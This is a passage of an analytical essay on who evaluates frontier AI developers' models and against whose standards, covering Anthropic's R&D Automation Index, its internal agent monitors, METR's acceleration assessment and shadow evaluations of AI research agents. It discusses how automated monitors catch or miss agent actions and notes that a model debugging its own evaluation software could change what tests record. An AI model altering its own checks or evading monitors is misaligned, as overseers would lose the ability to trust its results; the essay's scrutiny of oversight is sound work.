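Some systems can at least detect when a measure stops serving its goal. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, an automated system that ran four rounds of training on a 30-billion-parameter language model without human help. Partway through, its internal score reached record highs while results on an external measure did not improve. The system then began rejecting candidates with suspiciously high internal scores. This is impressive and close to what a human auditor would do, but the system needed the external results to discover the problem, and it continued to pursue the objective people had given it.

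Chen and colleagues propose a benchmark that gives systems outdated or badly specified objectives and scores whether they notice. One sign of success would be that a system abandons a line of work while its score is still rising, and later evidence supports that decision. They say researchers could build this benchmark now, but nobody had done so by July 2026. Its designers would have to decide which objectives count as outdated and what evidence would show that a system was right to abandon one.

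## Who evaluates the developers' models, and against whose aims?

AI developers already use their own models to evaluate those models' work, and they publish some of the results as evidence about safety or the pace of progress. Outside researchers check part of this evidence, often at the developer's invitation, but they have much less influence over what the developers choose to measure.

### How Claude rated its own share of the work

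In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much its Claude models contribute to building their successors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as one of three measurements to help the public follow what happens inside AI companies. The index rates research and development tasks on a scale from Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as the level where AI "leads" the work, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

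By August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work had reached AL3 or higher, and none had reached AL5.

To estimate how much of its AI R&D work Claude leads, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Claude then studied how people carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude judge assigned the levels of AI contribution. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that no standard method exists.

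A lenient judge could considerably inflate the share of work that Claude "leads" (AL4), because most of the work is one level below, at AL3. Suppose the judge wrongly promoted one in ten AL3 tasks to AL4 and made no other mistakes. If exactly 90% of the work is at AL3 or AL4, the true share that Claude leads would be 19% rather than about 26%, since 19 + 0.1 × 71 is about 26. The rise since February is harder to explain by leniency, because an equally lenient judge would have reported more than 1% in February too, unless very little work had reached AL3 by then.

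Anthropic could have people rate a sample of the tasks, but their opinions may not be a reliable standard either. Records of what happened would be better where they exist. In a study of its programming tool, Claude Code, Anthropic had a model classify each session, then compared the labels with automatic logs. In more than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as writing or changing code, the logs recorded changes to code. This check is useful, but researchers cannot tell from such a log whether the person or Claude led the work.

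Anthropic's second measurement concerns oversight. About 30,000 agents work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checks each action before it takes effect. In August, the monitor blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system looks at finished work and sends about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. These numbers cover only what the monitors caught, so people would have to read a random sample of the transcripts that no system flagged to estimate what was missed.

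Developers also use models in the tests on which they base their public statements about safety. Anthropic's open-source auditing tools, Petri and Bloom, use judge models to score how a model behaves in conversation. OpenAI uses GPT-4.1 to score its own models on HealthBench, although it compared the grader's verdicts with physicians'. Anthropic disclosed in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it had used the model to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluations. This goes further than grading, because a model that edits the test software could in principle change what the test records.

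### Grader, evaluator and standard

An evaluation can be independent of the developer in three ways. The grader is independent if the verdicts come from people, programs or another company's model. Replacing the index's Claude judge with another model would remove any favouritism towards Claude, though models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The evaluator is independent if another organisation selects the evidence, runs the test and reports the result. The standard is independent if somebody other than the developer decides what to measure and which result should lead to action.

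An evaluation can be independent of the developer in one respect but not in others. The R&D Automation Index takes part of its standard, the scale, from Epoch AI, but Anthropic ran the evaluation and Claude did the grading. When a company hires an auditor to check whether it follows its own safety policy, the evaluator comes from outside but the standard is the company's. The auditor may catch violations, but if the policy leaves out the most serious danger, the company can pass the audit even when that danger is obvious.

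### An exam that outsiders set

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI's ability to do AI research using shadow evaluation, their term for a method that doesn't rely on a developer's standard. They gave agents the main question of a research paper that was not yet public and asked the researchers who wrote that paper to grade the results.

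They had reasons to avoid the two usual methods. Automatically scored tests only cover tasks where success is easy to define, such as making a small model train faster. Blind peer review covers open-ended research but is unreliable. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the ones that reviewers accepted.

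The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was designed for. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, rented processors, web access and $3,000 to spend on calls to the model.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed most of the technical problems they ran into. People fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. Nine of eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

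The research was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the original authors gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It never fundamentally changed direction after that, even when the results were disappointing.

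Each agent could also have its paper reviewed by a second agent, which saw only the finished document and the conference's review form. This reviewer never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults the human experts did, but listed the worst among numerous minor complaints, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. They gave more weight to an outside AI reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts, and both cited it in their final reports.

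On this evidence, a model can judge its own work harshly. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have reached the same verdicts. A fairer test would include some papers that deserve acceptance.

The human grades have limits too. The graders were coauthors of the evaluation and knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also already answered the same questions themselves, so they may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are a very small sample, although a repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way. Stronger models have come out since. Still, bias alone probably doesn't explain such low scores and basic faults, and Kirgis and colleagues have published the reviews so that other experts can dispute them.

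This is consistent with Anthropic's 26%, because the index counts tasks, while the shadow evaluations test whether an agent can carry a whole project from a question to a convincing answer. An agent might lead every programming task in a project and still choose the wrong experiment. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research, as opposed to improving an already specified score. If most of it is improving such scores, the index is more relevant for predicting the pace of progress.

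### Checking a developer against its own policy

METR evaluates Anthropic independently, but against a standard that Anthropic largely wrote. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the sample size, the wording and coarseness of the questions, and the kind of survey used, because people had given badly calibrated answers to such surveys in its earlier research.

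METR also objected to the aim, because Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. If acceleration is itself dangerous, better evidence that full automation has not arrived would not show that the situation is safe. An auditor can therefore question a developer's standard as well as its evidence, but METR could only criticize, since it had no power to rewrite the policy.

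Anthropic's current policy, from July 2026, does contain a threshold for acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it in two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects that overall AI capabilities are advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The automation of research by AI plausibly explains the change, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

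METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out of months of work inside the company. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the main result is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably caused most of the acceleration.

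Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and writes in a personal capacity.

The two positions are closer than they sound, because the interval extends well to either side of two. If a best estimate of two is enough, the threshold has been reached or very nearly reached. Someone who wants to be 95% sure that the rate has doubled would have to wait. If AI was already speeding up research by October 2025, METR's baseline may also be too high for the policy's purpose, and the true multiple would be larger. More data would reduce METR's uncertainty but would not show that doubling is the right point at which to act. Anthropic chose that threshold, and people who bear the risks might prefer 1.5.

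Anthropic also controlled what METR could publish. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose these redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports a reply from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He says METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions" and accepts that the redactions make its work harder to check. But he argues that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers accelerate, increasing the risk METR is worried about.

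This reason is serious and may be correct, but it means readers who once had to trust Anthropic now have to trust METR. That is an improvement, since The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR gets its money mainly from philanthropies and accepts free computing credits, but no money, from the major AI companies. Yet METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have drawn different conclusions from it, but they cannot see it. One compromise would be to let a second organisation see the same evidence under the same conditions and report whether it agrees with METR.

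### Pledges, accords and laws

Anthropic plans to go further and embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They will check Anthropic's safety work, disclose incidents and track measures like the R&D Automation Index. McCandlish says METR's assessment was separate from this plan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has pledged to match the plan, according to the news agency ANI.

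Embedding several organisations should help, because a company would find it more awkward to drop one critic while the others stay. But evaluators could monitor Anthropic's metrics without having any say in choosing them. An embedded evaluator might decide that a few decisions about model design matter more than thousands of routine tasks, and that the share of tasks Claude leads is therefore the wrong metric. Under a narrow agreement, she could only confirm that share. The agreement would have to let her propose other measures and require Anthropic to supply the data for them.

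Industry leaders disagree about how much outside oversight AI companies need. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argue that companies can set a safe pace for AI on their own, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wants companies to rely on independent evaluators and advisers. President Trump has rejected new rules.

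Trump did support the White House accord, which he and six technology companies signed in September. The Associated Press describes it as a voluntary agreement under which the companies police themselves. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Altman as saying that the companies also agreed to establish standards and best practices. The external auditor would then check the companies against standards they had helped write.

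Legislation can change who audits, who sets the standard, or both. California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors, which can help customers find out who an auditor is but does not by itself determine what the auditor should look for. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents do not settle whether it complies with the law, or to investigate risks on a European scale. Legislators set the basic duties, but developers can help write the code of practice that fills in the details.

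| Arrangement | Who grades | Who runs the evaluation | Who sets the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D Automation Index | A Claude judge | Anthropic | Anthropic, using Epoch AI's scale |
| Shadow evaluations (Kirgis and colleagues) | The papers' original authors | Outside researchers | The conference's criteria, as the authors apply them |
| Acceleration assessment (METR) | METR's researchers | METR, with data from Anthropic | METR for the estimate, Anthropic for the threshold |
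| EU AI Act | The AI Office or its experts | The AI Office | EU law, with details in a code of practice |

### Borrowing the authority of standards

Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, explain why it matters who writes the standard. They start from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of a standard as an agreed way to carry out a technical process. Experts develop the standard, and a recognised professional body usually approves it. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, has voting procedures, rules for balanced representation and ways of dealing with objections. Such a process gives people some reason to follow the resulting standard even when no law requires it.

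Abdu and Jacobs argue that in other industries, people first agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check whether a product meets it. In AI, companies and researchers release evaluations before anyone has agreed on a standard, and policymakers then treat the evaluations as if they were standards. Abdu and Jacobs call this the standards metaphor. It makes a company's test look neutral, expert and valid for everyone, although the company may have designed the test alone and chosen it from many others.

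The metaphor also changes who counts as an expert. OpenAI describes its evaluations as part of its work on child safety, bias and elections. If a test of election misinformation is treated as a standard, the people who built it start to look like authorities on elections. Questions that voters, teachers or civil rights lawyers might answer differently become technical problems for AI researchers.

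Some of this evidence can be read more charitably. Abdu and Jacobs cite Senate testimony by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who compared AI with aircraft and cars, said that the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and called for funding for measurement. They read this as a way to delay regulation and keep industry expertise at the centre. But Amodei was also admitting that existing tests deserve little authority, which is what many critics of benchmarks say. The essay shows how companies and officials talk about evaluations, but it does not measure how often that language changed a policy.

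A recent proposal fits their account better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards. He reports that the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's main test set fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since dropped below 0.8.

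The measure is attractive because it needs no judge model and because OpenAI published the figures even though they help its competitors. But thezvi notes that perplexity measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, are almost level on OpenAI's graph because most of the progress between them came from later stages of training. If the industry agreed to limit perplexity, as Altman's call for "common limits" might imply, developers could keep making models more capable without breaching the limit. Comparing different companies' models is also difficult because they split text into pieces of different sizes, and larger pieces are harder to predict.

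Perplexity may still turn out to be a good part of a shared standard, but Abdu and Jacobs would want people to agree on what a limit should protect against before asking whether perplexity tracks it. They propose that policymakers make sure standards come before evaluations, and that the process represents a range of interests, above all the public's.

They do not expect this to remove politics from evaluation. Companies have long tried to influence standards bodies, for instance by promoting complicated standards that small competitors cannot afford to meet. Since the 1980s, groups of private firms have also written their own standards to avoid slower public deliberation. A formal process can therefore still serve the same companies, with more authority than before.

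### What developers know that outsiders do not

Developers can argue that only they can evaluate their models well. They know how they trained a model, have access to unreleased versions, and employ many of the people who understand the technology best. An outside committee might choose a measure that is impossible to collect or easy to game.

The acceleration assessment supports part of this reply. Thezvi observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. Including Anthropic's unreleased models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. Without Anthropic's cooperation, METR would have had a much less complete picture.

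But developers can share access, as Anthropic did. At present they mostly decide for themselves when to do so. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes in *When AI Builds AI* that public knowledge about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but did not mention this in the 81-page system card. When only developers know something, that is a good reason to require them to disclose it to evaluators, but a weaker reason to leave the evaluation to them.

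Developers' expertise also covers only some of the questions an evaluation raises. An engineer at Anthropic is probably better placed than a member of the public to say whether the 26% figure is accurate, or whether a proposed measure would be easy to game. But she has no special knowledge of how much acceleration society should accept in return for faster medical research. Abdu and Jacobs write that governing by evaluation would mean assessing both whether a system meets its goals and whether those goals serve the public. Developers' knowledge is essential for the first assessment, but in the second they are one interested party among several, with a great deal of money at stake.
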